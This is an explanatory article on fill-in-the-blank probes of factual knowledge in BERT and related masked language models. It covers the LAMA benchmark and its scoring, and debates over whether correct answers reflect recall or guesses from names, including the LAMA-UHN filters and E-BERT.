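# Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge in BERT and other masked language models

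## What is a factual cloze probe?

A factual cloze probe is a fill-in-the-blank test of the facts a language model has picked up from its training text. The tester takes a fact from a database, writes it as a sentence, hides one word and checks whether the model's top prediction matches the database. The usual example is "Dante was born in [MASK]", with Florence as the answer. Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a text is.

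BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, is unusually well suited to cloze probes because it learned by filling in blanks. It is the standard example of a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Since 2019, researchers have used cloze probes to estimate how many facts BERT and related models hold, and almost from the start they have disagreed about what a correct answer proves.

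### How BERT learns

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the training procedure. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and rarer ones are split into pieces. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of "Togo", which the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits into "To" and "##go". One [MASK] stands for one token, so a country whose name takes two tokens cannot be the answer to a simple cloze prompt.

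The program then picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token at a chosen position with [MASK] in 80% of cases, replaces it with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in 10%. If it picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", BERT usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. BERT is trained to predict "hairy" in all three cases. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases to reduce the mismatch between the training text and the texts that people later feed to the model, which don't contain [MASK].

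BERT computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sentence. An output layer turns the vector at the masked position into a score *z* for every entry in the vocabulary *V*, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w_i = v \mid w_{\setminus i}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $w_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with token *i* hidden. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the original token gets a higher probability. The adjustment works the same way whether the hidden token is "the" or "Florence", so the procedure doesn't single out facts. Devlin and colleagues ran a million training steps on 3.3 billion words, about 40 passes through the text. English Wikipedia made up 2.5 billion of those words, and a collection of books made up the rest. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has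 340 million.

The other large family, which includes the GPT models, learns to predict the next word. A next-word model breaks the probability of a text into a chain in which each token depends only on those before it:

$$P(w) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

When the blank is in the middle of a sentence, BERT can also use the words after it. In "Patrick Oboya plays in [MASK] position", the word "position" shows that the answer is a role on the field. A next-word model would have only "Patrick Oboya plays in" as context, and might reasonably continue with a city or a league.

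Masked and next-word models are nevertheless closely related. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) trained a small next-word model, Gemma-3, on masked text. It let the model use later tokens as well as earlier ones, added a mask token to the vocabulary and hid 30% of the text, but kept the same output layer. Most of the paper's experiments were on ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT that still learns by filling blanks.

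### From a fact to a prompt

Cloze probes take their facts from databases that store them as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, born in, Florence). Somebody writes one template for all the facts that share a relation. The template is a sentence pattern such as "[X] was born in [Y]", with one slot for the subject and one for the object. Filling in the subject and putting [MASK] in place of the object gives the cloze prompt. In the notation of Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, a fact is a triple $(s, r, o)$, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt made by putting subject *s* into the template for relation *r*.

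Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the first widely used collection of such prompts, the LAMA benchmark. It sorts relations by how many subjects can share an object:

- In a one-to-one (1-1) relation, such as "capital of", each subject has its own object.
- In a many-to-one (N-1) relation, such as place of birth, each subject has one object but many subjects share it.
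- In a many-to-many (N-M) relation, such as "shares a border with", a subject can have several correct objects and an object several subjects.

The type of relation affects how often guessing succeeds. Someone who answers "Paris" to every question about capitals will be right at most once, but someone who does the same for birthplaces will be right for everyone in the test who was born in Paris. Many-to-many relations pose a different problem because the database entry under test is only one of several true answers. For example, BERT-large's first choice for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with [MASK]" was India, while the entry under test was Uganda, and Kenya has relations with both.

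### How the scoring works

For each prompt, the model's probabilities put all candidate words in order. Precision at *k*, or P@k, gives a fact 1 if the correct object is among the first *k* words and 0 if it is not. P@1, the figure that most papers report, therefore counts only first choices. The overall score is an average of averages:

$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}(o \mid t_r(s)) \le k\big]$$

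Here *R* is the set of relations in the test, and $D_r$ is the set of facts that belong to relation *r*, each written as a subject-object pair. The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The inner sum gives a score for each relation, and the outer sum averages those scores, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 facts right in one relation and 10 of 100 in another scores 50%, although it answers 83% of all the prompts correctly.

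Some prompts have several true answers, so Petroni and colleagues remove the other valid objects from the candidates before ranking the one being tested. This works only for answers listed in the data. Wiland and colleagues still count the problem among LAMA's weaknesses. They give the example of a prompt about Germany's neighbours for which "Poland" is the expected answer and "Denmark" counts as an error.

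Terminology varies slightly between papers. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) calls the same measure Hits@k, because "precision" usually means something else in research on search engines. Zhong and colleagues describe their scores as "micro-averaged", which elsewhere usually means pooling all the facts, but their formula, like the one above, averages over relations.

A published example shows what information the measure keeps and what it discards. Petroni and colleagues printed BERT-large's five most probable completions of "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]", with their log-probabilities. Conti, a composer, was born in Florence in 1682. The last column below converts the log-probabilities to percentages, assuming they are natural logarithms.

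| Completion | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
| Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

BERT-large ranks Rome first, ahead of Florence by a margin too small to show at one decimal place. The fact therefore scores 0 at P@1, as it would if Florence ranked ten-thousandth, but it scores 1 at P@10 because Florence is among the top ten predictions.

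All five cities are Italian, and together they receive about two thirds of the probability. BERT-large may have learned a little about Conti's biography. It may also have learned nothing about Conti, since an Italian-sounding name followed by "was born in" would be enough to make it favour large Italian cities. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, the fact would have counted as known, but either explanation could still have been correct.

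A confident answer doesn't prove that the model knows the fact either. For "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]", BERT-large gave Paris a probability of about 61% and London, its second choice, about 3%. Paris is correct, but most people would also guess it from the name Adolphe.

### Why researchers wanted such a test

Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted in the traditional way. A knowledge base such as Wikidata stores its triples explicitly, and extracting new ones from text takes a chain of programs that find the names, work out which expressions refer to the same thing, match them to database entries and identify the relation. These programs often need hand-labelled examples and a fixed list of relations, and a mistake early in the chain affects every later step. A language model learns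 from raw text, and a user can ask it about any relation that fits into a sentence. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) add in their survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, that people who cannot write database queries could question such a store in ordinary language.

The tests also took little compute. Researchers usually compared language models by fine-tuning them, that is, training each one further on labelled examples of a task. Fine-tuning takes time and changes the model's parameters, which makes it harder to tell which facts the model learned in its original training. A cloze probe leaves the parameters unchanged. Wiland and colleagues recommend probing as a low-compute way to compare models that differ in size or training.

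Researchers still use cloze probes. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested BERT and ModernBERT alongside next-word models of up to 12 billion parameters, using a variant of the probe that scores whole sentences. They prefer cloze statements to ordinary questions because fluency and style affect the results less.

### Two meanings of "knowing a fact"

Petroni and colleagues defined knowledge in a way that a program could check. A model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the masked object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They regarded the resulting scores as a lower bound on what the model knows, since a different template might have brought out facts that theirs missed. But the test can also credit a model with facts it doesn't know, and enough of these errors could push the score above the true figure. Petroni and colleagues recognized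 part of this problem, warning that BERT-large might not be succeeding "for the right reasons" and might have learned only which names tend to occur together.

The stricter standard is entity-specific recall, which requires a correct answer that depends on which subject the prompt names and that nobody could have guessed from the form of the name, the template or the relation's usual answers. Poerner and colleagues explain the need for it with the example of a quiz contestant who gives the same two answers as BERT-base. The contestant correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, but says Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The score is 50%, but the second answer makes it doubtful that the contestant knew the first.

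The quiz also shows why dependence on the subject is not enough. The contestant's answer changed with the actor, but only because the name changed. Guesses can also come from the template. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and compared the predictions with those for complete prompts. They concluded that BERT mostly does "guided guessing", in which the template sets the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

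*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the definition of knowledge behind LAMA with definitions from philosophy, which have long excluded lucky guesses. One philosophical account defines knowledge as true belief and excludes guesses because a belief has to cohere with other beliefs. Another excludes them because they lack justification. LAMA's definition requires neither coherence nor justification, and one successful wording is enough. A model could complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, answer Hamburg when the wording changes, and still count as knowing the capital.

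Entity-specific recall demands less than these philosophical accounts, since it requires no justification and no understanding of what follows from the fact. Giving the same answer to every wording is not enough to show recall, because a model can guess consistently from a name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested this on next-word models with invented people, about whom no model can have memorised anything. From GPT-2 XL alone, they collected 8,352 predictions that recurred across rewordings of the same question and fitted a known shortcut, such as guessing from the sound of a name.

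They also examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. For 510 of these, the answer probably came from a shortcut, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that memorisation was unlikely. These figures rest on indirect signs, such as Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame, and concern a next-word model rather than BERT. They still suggest that the two definitions can classify a large share of correct answers differently.

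How much the disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model meant to replace a knowledge base needs entity-specific recall, because a knowledge base has to return "French" for Daniel Ceccaldi as well as for Jean Marais. The looser definition may be enough for a quick comparison of models if they are equally good at guessing. Otherwise, the model that guesses better can score higher without storing more facts.

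## How well did BERT do on the original LAMA benchmark?

On T-REx, by far the largest of LAMA's four sets of facts, BERT-large ranked the correct object first 32.3% of the time. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%, and a program that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues concluded from this near-tie between BERT-large and the program that BERT-large holds relational knowledge comparable to that of an automatically extracted knowledge base. But the program was given a lot of help, and the tie disappears when the relations are split by type.

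### Where the facts came from

LAMA, short for "Language Model Analysis", reuses four collections that other people had made for other purposes.

| Source | Relations | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,527 | "Dante was born in [MASK]" |
| T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | "The official language of Mauritius is [MASK]" |
| ConceptNet | 16 | 11,458 | "Ravens can [MASK]" |
| SQuAD | – | 305 | "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]" |

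Google released the first collection to help researchers build programs that find relations in text. *50,000 Lessons on How to Read* (Orr, 2013) describes nearly 10,000 examples of birthplaces and over 40,000 of places of education. At least five people judged each example against an excerpt from Wikipedia. *New data release* (Gabrilovich, 2014) added dates of birth, places of death and educational degrees. Petroni and colleagues dropped the two relations about education because most answers were longer than one token. They kept 2,937 birthplaces, 1,825 birth dates and 765 places of death. LAMA's one-token limit also excludes some birthplaces, such as New York City, the answer in Orr's sample entry about a congressman.

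*T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) is much broader. It matches 11 million Wikidata triples to sentences from 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts. LAMA uses at most 1,000 of these facts for each of 41 relations. A program did the matching, so some sentences don't express the fact they are paired with, but 97.8% of the matches checked in a test set were correct. Most later studies use only the T-REx part of LAMA.

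ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements rather than facts about named people and places. For each statement, Petroni and colleagues looked up an existing sentence that contained both the subject and the object, and masked the object, instead of using a template. From SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, they chose 305 that make sense without the accompanying passage and rewrote them by hand as statements.

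BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which expresses the facts from every source except ConceptNet, apart from the few faulty matches in T-REx. BERT's wrong answers on these sources are therefore mostly failures to retain or retrieve facts that were in its training text.

### Design choices

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx. Because other templates gave better or worse results for some relations, they argued that the scores were a lower bound.

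LAMA allowed only single-token answers because longer ones need a search procedure with extra settings, such as how many partial answers to keep and how to correct for length. Changing those settings would change the score even if the model stayed the same. But the single-token rule would exclude 32% of the names of UN member states for the version of BERT that distinguishes upper and lower case, by Wiland and colleagues' count.

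The blank is always the object. A tester can ask for the subject by including the reverse relation, such as "contained by" for "contains". Petroni and colleagues never masked the relation because it usually takes several words to express and can be worded in so many ways that it is unclear which wording should count as correct.

The models in the original LAMA study had vocabularies of very different sizes. ELMo, an earlier model that reads text in both directions, has about 800,000 words, while BERT has about 30,000 tokens. Ranking the right word first is harder with more candidates, so every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

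The last choice, removing other valid answers before ranking, follows a rule from research on completing knowledge bases. Petroni and colleagues describe it as removing valid objects found "in the training data". But LAMA has no training data, as Zhong and colleagues note, so it is unclear how many true answers the rule removes. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, give an example in which the rule would have failed. A model asked which language Barack Obama speaks gets no credit for "Indonesian" when the expected answer is "English", although Wikidata lists both.

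### What BERT had to beat

The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, which Petroni and colleagues call the frequency baseline. It ranks words by how often they are the correct object for a relation in the test itself. No method that always gives the same answer for a relation can score higher, but a real guesser wouldn't have seen the test answers. When Zhong and colleagues instead took the most common answers from a separate set of Wikidata facts, the score on T-REx fell to 17.3%.

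The second comparison is with relation extraction, the traditional way of filling a knowledge base from text. Petroni and colleagues took a 2017 program trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled with Wikidata relations and ran it on the sentences known to express the test facts. The program extracted triples, each with a confidence score, and these formed a small knowledge base. To answer a test item, the system looked up the triples with that item's subject and relation and ranked their objects.

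The lookup works only if the system can tell which database entry a name in the text refers to, a step known as entity linking. Petroni and colleagues tried two versions:

- The naive version requires an exact match between strings, so a triple about "Dante Alighieri" is no help with a question about "Dante".
- The oracle version has access to the right answer. If the program extracts any triple with the right relation from a sentence, the oracle links its subject and object to the correct ones.

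If the program reads "Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna" and wrongly extracts (Dante, born in, Ravenna), the oracle changes Ravenna to Florence, and the system gets credit for a fact it got wrong. Its score on T-REx is therefore closer to a measure of how often the program detected that a sentence was about a relation such as birthplace. The naive version scored 6.1%, so the oracle accounts for most of the 33.8%. The naive version's exact matching is cruder than what a working system would use, and a realistic pipeline of the time would probably have scored between the two.

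BERT had its own advantage in having processed more text than the extraction program. Petroni and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving the program another 103 million words of Wikipedia, and found no significant change. This is weak evidence that the amount of text didn't matter, because BERT's training text was about 30 times larger than the added text.

For SQuAD, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and then uses a neural network to pick an answer from them. They restricted DrQA to single-token answers too. Its neural network had been trained on other SQuAD questions, so the test questions resembled its training data.

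### The scores

The table gives P@1 in percent. Petroni and colleagues ran each baseline only on the sources it suited.

| System | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Relation extraction, naive | 1.2 | 6.1 | – | – |
| Relation extraction, oracle | 7.6 | 33.8 | – | – |
| DrQA | – | – | – | 37.5 |
| fairseq-fconv | 2.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
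| Transformer-XL | 1.6 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| ELMo (original) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT-base | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |

The two BERT models were the only language models to beat the majority baseline on T-REx or Google-RE. This doesn't show that models learn facts better by predicting masked words, because the next-word models Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv had trained on 103 million words, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion. Petroni and colleagues said explicitly that they were comparing finished models, not training methods. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base but scored only 1.2 points higher on T-REx.

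BERT-large's 10.5% on Google-RE is the average of three quite different results. It got 16.1% of birthplaces and 14.0% of places of death right, but only 1.4% of birth dates, below the majority baseline's 1.9%. It beat the oracle system overall by 2.9 points, mostly because of places of death, where the oracle system scored 7.2%.

The scores also depend considerably on which facts are tested. T-REx and Google-RE both include places of birth and death, but for different samples of people. In Zhong and colleagues' breakdown, BERT-base scores 21.1% on birthplaces and 27.9% on places of death in T-REx, compared with 14.9% and 13.1% in Google-RE.

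On SQuAD, DrQA's first answer was right about twice as often as BERT-large's. The gap was much smaller at P@10, with 63.5% for DrQA and 57.1% for BERT-large. Petroni and colleagues called this difference "remarkably small", and it amounts to only about 20 of the 305 questions. But P@10 is a lenient measure. BERT usually predicts words of the right type, such as cities when the answer is a city, so ten guesses will often include the right answer. On T-REx, BERT also had the correct object among its top ten predictions in around 60% of cases and among its top hundred in 80%.

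A year later, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, ran DrQA on Google-RE and T-REx as well, after turning the templates into questions. It scored 43.3% on Google-RE, four times as much as BERT-large, but only 25.8% on T-REx, where BERT-large was ahead. They also gave BERT-large a paragraph to read along with each prompt, without any further training:

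| P@1 in percent | Google-RE | T-REx | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, prompt only | 10.5 | 32.3 | 17.4 |
| BERT-large with the top paragraph from DrQA's search | 40.8 | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| BERT-large with the matching Wikipedia text | 78.0 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| DrQA | 43.3 | 25.8 | 37.5 |

When given the search result, BERT-large roughly matched DrQA on two sources and did much better on T-REx. The effect of adding text is clearest for birth dates, where BERT-large got 1.4% right from the prompt alone and 98.1% with the matching text, which usually states the date. It could interpret the prompt and copy the date from a text, but it had not retained the dates from training.

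### Where the evidence is strong

BERT's results on T-REx differ by type of relation. The last column is BERT-large's score minus the majority baseline, in percentage points.

| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Majority baseline | Oracle extraction | BERT-large | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 10.3 |
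| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 2.3 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 | 10.3 |

The one-to-one result is very strong, but it covers only two relations, "capital" and "capital of", which express the same kind of fact from opposite ends. Giving the same answer every time would almost always be wrong for these relations, so BERT-large must have been using the subject. However, some of the answers require no knowledge. Zhong and colleagues give the example "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo".

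These two relations contain under 3% of the T-REx facts, but they account for about a third of BERT-large's lead over the majority baseline because the overall score gives each relation equal weight. Without them, the lead falls from 10.3 points to 7.1. BERT-large also no longer nearly ties with the oracle system, averaging 30.1% on the other 39 relations compared with the oracle's 35.0%. In the overall score, BERT-large's wide lead on capitals offsets its large deficit on many-to-many relations.

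The 2.3-point margin on many-to-many relations is too small to support a strong claim about stored facts. BERT-base did slightly better than BERT-large on these relations, with 24.7%. But BERT-large may have stored more than 2.3% of the facts, because the model and the baseline can be right about different ones. BERT also had no information about which answers were common in the test, and in some relations a single answer covers more than half of the facts.

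The averages hide large differences between relations. Among the many-to-many relations, BERT-base with LAMA's templates scored 70.5% on which jurisdiction a law or office applies to and 0.0% on country of citizenship. Among the many-to-one relations, it scored 85.5% on manufacturers and less than 1% on religion, musical genre and playing position. BERT can score far below the majority baseline on low-scoring relations like these, which reduces its average margin over the baseline and partly obscures how well it does on other relations.

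### Is the score a lower bound?

To support reading LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, Petroni and colleagues compared LAMA with a traditional knowledge base, which also accepts only one form of query. If the database calls a relation "works-For" and the user asks for "is-working-for", the accuracy is zero, no matter how many employers the database contains.

The citizenship relation has this problem. LAMA's template, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", calls for a word like "French", but the expected answer is the name of a country. Rewording the prompt to "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]" raised BERT-base's score from 0.0% to 41.5%.

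Some of BERT-large's errors are also hardly errors. In the examples Petroni and colleagues printed, it completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" when the expected answer was "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, its top answer was "Labour", and the expected spelling, "Labor", ranked fifth. It placed the creation of *The Sharon Cuneta Show* in Manila, while the database lists the Philippines. On ConceptNet, it answered that a pond is for swimming, and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "fish".

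Whether all this makes the score a lower bound depends on the definition of knowledge. The argument is sound under Petroni and colleagues' own definition, because trying more sentences can only add to the facts that count as known. It fails if knowledge means entity-specific recall, because the score can include lucky guesses. The comparison with a database fails for the same reason. A database normally returns nothing when it doesn't contain a fact, but BERT always ranks all 21,000 candidates, so it always gives an answer.

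### Right for the wrong reasons?

Petroni and colleagues gave their warning about names that occur together when they discussed Google-RE, whose Wikipedia sentences were probably in BERT's training data.

To find out what went along with success, they calculated how strongly P@1 on T-REx correlated with several other quantities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 that there is no such tendency. Petroni and colleagues reported these values for BERT-large:

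| Quantity | Correlation with P@1 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the model's first choice | 0.42 |
| Similarity between the word vectors of subject and object | 0.31 |
| Mentions of the object in the training text | 0.20 |
| Number of words in the subject | 0.12 |
| Mentions of the subject in the training text | −0.05 |

The first value means that BERT-large was right more often when it was confident. The two counts of mentions show that it also did better when the answer was a common word, but not when the subject appeared often. One would expect this from a model that favours familiar answers, but not from one that mainly recalls what it has read about each subject.

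This is suggestive at most. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in P@1. Mention counts are extremely uneven, so this kind of measure can miss a real relationship. The calculation also pools relations as different as capitals and record labels, so an effect of the subject's fame within a single relation could easily have been lost in the pooled result.

Petroni and colleagues also checked how much the answers depended on the wording. They took up to 100 facts per relation, found ten Wikipedia sentences expressing each one, masked the object and recorded where the correct word ranked. The two BERT models and ELMo 5.5B gave the steadiest results and placed the correct word near the top on average. These models are also the most likely to have been trained on the same sentences, so they may have memorized them. However, the original ELMo came close to BERT without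 having been trained on Wikipedia. Full sentences probably contain enough clues to make the missing word easy to guess, even for the original ELMo, which scored only 4.7% on LAMA's bare templates.

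## Is BERT guessing from names?

BERT often does guess from names. When researchers removed facts that could be guessed from a name, BERT-base's score on T-REx fell from 31.1% to 21.8%. Most of that drop comes from facts like "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat", where the question contains the answer. The subtler guesses based on people's names, which started the debate, account for a smaller part.

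### The French actors

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) raised the problem within months of LAMA's release, in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, which they renamed *E-BERT* in a later version. They gave BERT-base the prompt "The native language of [X] is [MASK]", and it answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad. The correct answer was French for all four.

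To measure how much of the LAMA score comes from guessing, Poerner and colleagues made LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names". They started with the facts from T-REx and Google-RE and used two filters to remove those that are easy to guess from the subject's name.

### The two filters

The first filter deletes a fact if the answer appears anywhere in the subject's name, ignoring capital letters. It removes about 12% of all facts, but far more in some relations:

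| Relation | Facts deleted | Example of a deleted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 81% | Fiat Multipla, Fiat |
| Named after | 75% | Christmas Island, Christmas |
| Applies to jurisdiction | 73% | Australian Senate, Australia |
| Subclass of | 51% | lenticular galaxy, galaxy |
| Capital | 24% | Aberdeenshire, Aberdeen |

The second filter covers people, whose names can suggest an answer without containing it. It uses BERT-base's own associations:

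1. Split the person's name at the spaces, for example into "Tommy" and "Nilsson".
2. Put each part into the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]". For places of birth and death, the prompt has "city" instead of "language", and for nationality it has "country".
3. Delete the fact if the correct answer is among BERT-base's top three predictions for any part of the name.

BERT-base ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson" but outside the top three for "Tommy". One match is enough, so the filter deletes the fact that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish. It also deletes the fact that Christel Bodenstein was born in Munich, because Munich ranked third for both of her names.

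This filter applies to five relations in T-REx and two in Google-RE. It removes 63% of facts about which language a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality, but only 14% to 31% of those about places of birth and death. Together, the two filters reduce T-REx from about 34,000 facts to about 27,100.

BERT did not necessarily guess the deleted facts. Poerner and colleagues argue that if BERT associates the name "Jean" with French, a correct answer about Jean Marais is not enough evidence that it contains any information about him.

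### How far the scores fall

Poerner and colleagues first reported a drop of 5 to 10 points, depending on the model and the source of the facts. Zhong and colleagues later evaluated BERT-base with LAMA's hand-written templates and got the 31.1% and 21.8% quoted above.

RoBERTa, a masked language model that Facebook researchers trained on more text than BERT, also scores lower. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020) tested both models in *CoLAKE*. They limited all models to a shared vocabulary of about 18,000 tokens, so their scores differ slightly from those elsewhere. On T-REx, BERT-base fell from 32.5% to 23.3% and RoBERTa-base from 24.7% to 17.0%. On Google-RE, both models lost at least half their score.

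According to Poerner and colleagues' later figures, the first filter lowers BERT-base's average score across all 44 relations in T-REx and Google-RE by 6.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the second. BERT-base's score on manufacturers drops from 85.6% to 31.4%, and on "named after" from 61.6% to 5.0%. In many of these cases, it was evidently copying part of the subject's name, which is a reasonable way to answer who makes the Fiat Multipla but requires no knowledge of the car.

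The second filter looks minor mainly because it applies to only seven relations. On those seven, BERT-base loses 13 points on average. The true effect is probably larger, because that average includes nationality, where LAMA's faulty citizenship template keeps BERT-base at 0.0% with or without the filter.

The effect is clearest for native language. Filtering lowers BERT-base's score from 72.1% to 45.8%, so it had answered about 92% of the deleted facts correctly but only 46% of those that remained. If it recalls the same share of facts in both groups, recall can explain at most half of its correct answers on the deleted facts, and the rest most likely came from the names. Even its correct answers on the remaining facts may include many guesses, because the filter doesn't control for common answers. French is the answer to about 60% of LAMA's native-language questions.

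The best evidence that BERT stores facts remains after filtering. On "capital of", BERT-base scores 73.9% before filtering and 74.8% after. On "capital", where the filter removes cases like Aberdeenshire, its score drops from 62.2% to 51.5%, still far higher than it could get by always giving the same answer.

### Below the majority baseline

BERT-base beats the majority baseline on the full set of T-REx facts, by 31.1% to 22.0%, but trails it on the filtered set, by 21.8% to 23.8%. Its average lead therefore depended on facts where the name helps in guessing the answer. Without those facts, the average gives no evidence that BERT-base knows more than which answers are common.

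That is an average, however, and the capitals show how much individual relations can differ from it. The baseline's access to the test answers also affects the comparison. By Zhong and colleagues' count, the answer to 72% of the continent questions is Antarctica, which no sensible guesser would pick without having seen the test. BERT-base scores 25.1% on the filtered version of this relation. This relation alone accounts for about 1.1 points of BERT-base's overall deficit relative to the baseline, which is more than half of it.

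Poor templates also affect the scores. BERT-base scores below 1% on five of the 41 filtered relations, including citizenship and occupation. Zhong and colleagues reached 38.4% on the filtered facts with optimised prompts, although such prompts can pick up answers from the facts used to train them. So the comparison with the baseline undermines the claim that the LAMA average shows stored knowledge, but it doesn't show that BERT has none.

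### Replacing the name with a vector

If BERT relies too heavily on names, one remedy is to give it another source of information about the people and things they refer to. Poerner and colleagues did this with E-BERT, which combines BERT with Wikipedia2Vec, an existing method that represents words and Wikipedia pages as vectors in a single space. Wikipedia2Vec learns from which words occur near each other, which pages are linked, and which words surround each link. The vector for Jean Marais's page therefore reflects its links with other pages and the words around links to it, not the spelling of his name.

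BERT can't use these vectors directly, because its own input vectors follow a different system. But many words have a vector in both systems, so Poerner and colleagues used them to fit a linear map *W* from one to the other by least squares:

$$\min_W \sum_{x} \lVert W f(x) - e(x) \rVert^2$$

Here *x* runs over the shared words, $f(x)$ is a word's Wikipedia2Vec vector and $e(x)$ is its input vector in BERT. Wikipedia2Vec represents words and pages in the same vector space, so a map fitted on words also works for pages. BERT normally receives "Jean Marais" as three tokens, "Jean", "Mara" and "##is". E-BERT replaces them with one mapped vector for the page and leaves the rest of the prompt and all of BERT's parameters unchanged.

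A second variant, E-BERT-concat, supplies both the vector and the name, separated by a slash. The table gives P@1 in percent, averaged over T-REx and Google-RE. ERNIE and KnowBert are earlier BERT-type models that also combine names with entity vectors, but they need further training to do so.

| Model | All facts | After first filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
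| E-BERT, vector only | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| E-BERT, vector and name | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 25.6 | 24.6 |

BERT-base and vector-only E-BERT score almost the same on the full LAMA set, but removing the questions with helpful names lowers BERT-base's score by nine points and E-BERT's by less than one. The full LAMA score therefore doesn't show whether a model reads names well or has better information about the subjects.

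The combined model beats both by about seven points on the full set, so the name and the vector must each lead to some correct answers that the other misses. But it still sometimes guesses from names, as BERT does. For Sylvia Lopez, another French-speaking actor, BERT-base and the combined model answer Spanish, while vector-only E-BERT answers French.

E-BERT's results don't measure how many facts BERT itself stored, since the extra information comes from Wikipedia2Vec's vectors, but they show that BERT can often produce the right answer when its input properly identifies the person. E-BERT may also be guessing from these vectors. If the vector for an actor's page lies close to those of other French pages, "French" is a good answer to almost any question about the actor's language or nationality.

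### Does the filter delete more than guesses?

E-BERT can also be used to check the second filter. Vector-only E-BERT mostly doesn't get names as input, so its score should barely change if the filter removed only name-based guesses. The table shows P@1 in percent before and after the second filter, leaving out nationality.

| Relation | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | E-BERT before | E-BERT after |
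|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 72.1 | 45.8 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
| Language used | 65.0 | 37.7 | 54.0 | 42.9 |
| Place of death (T-REx) | 28.2 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 21.5 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 20.6 | 9.8 | 26.5 | 20.3 |
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 14.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| Place of death (Google-RE) | 13.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 7.5 |

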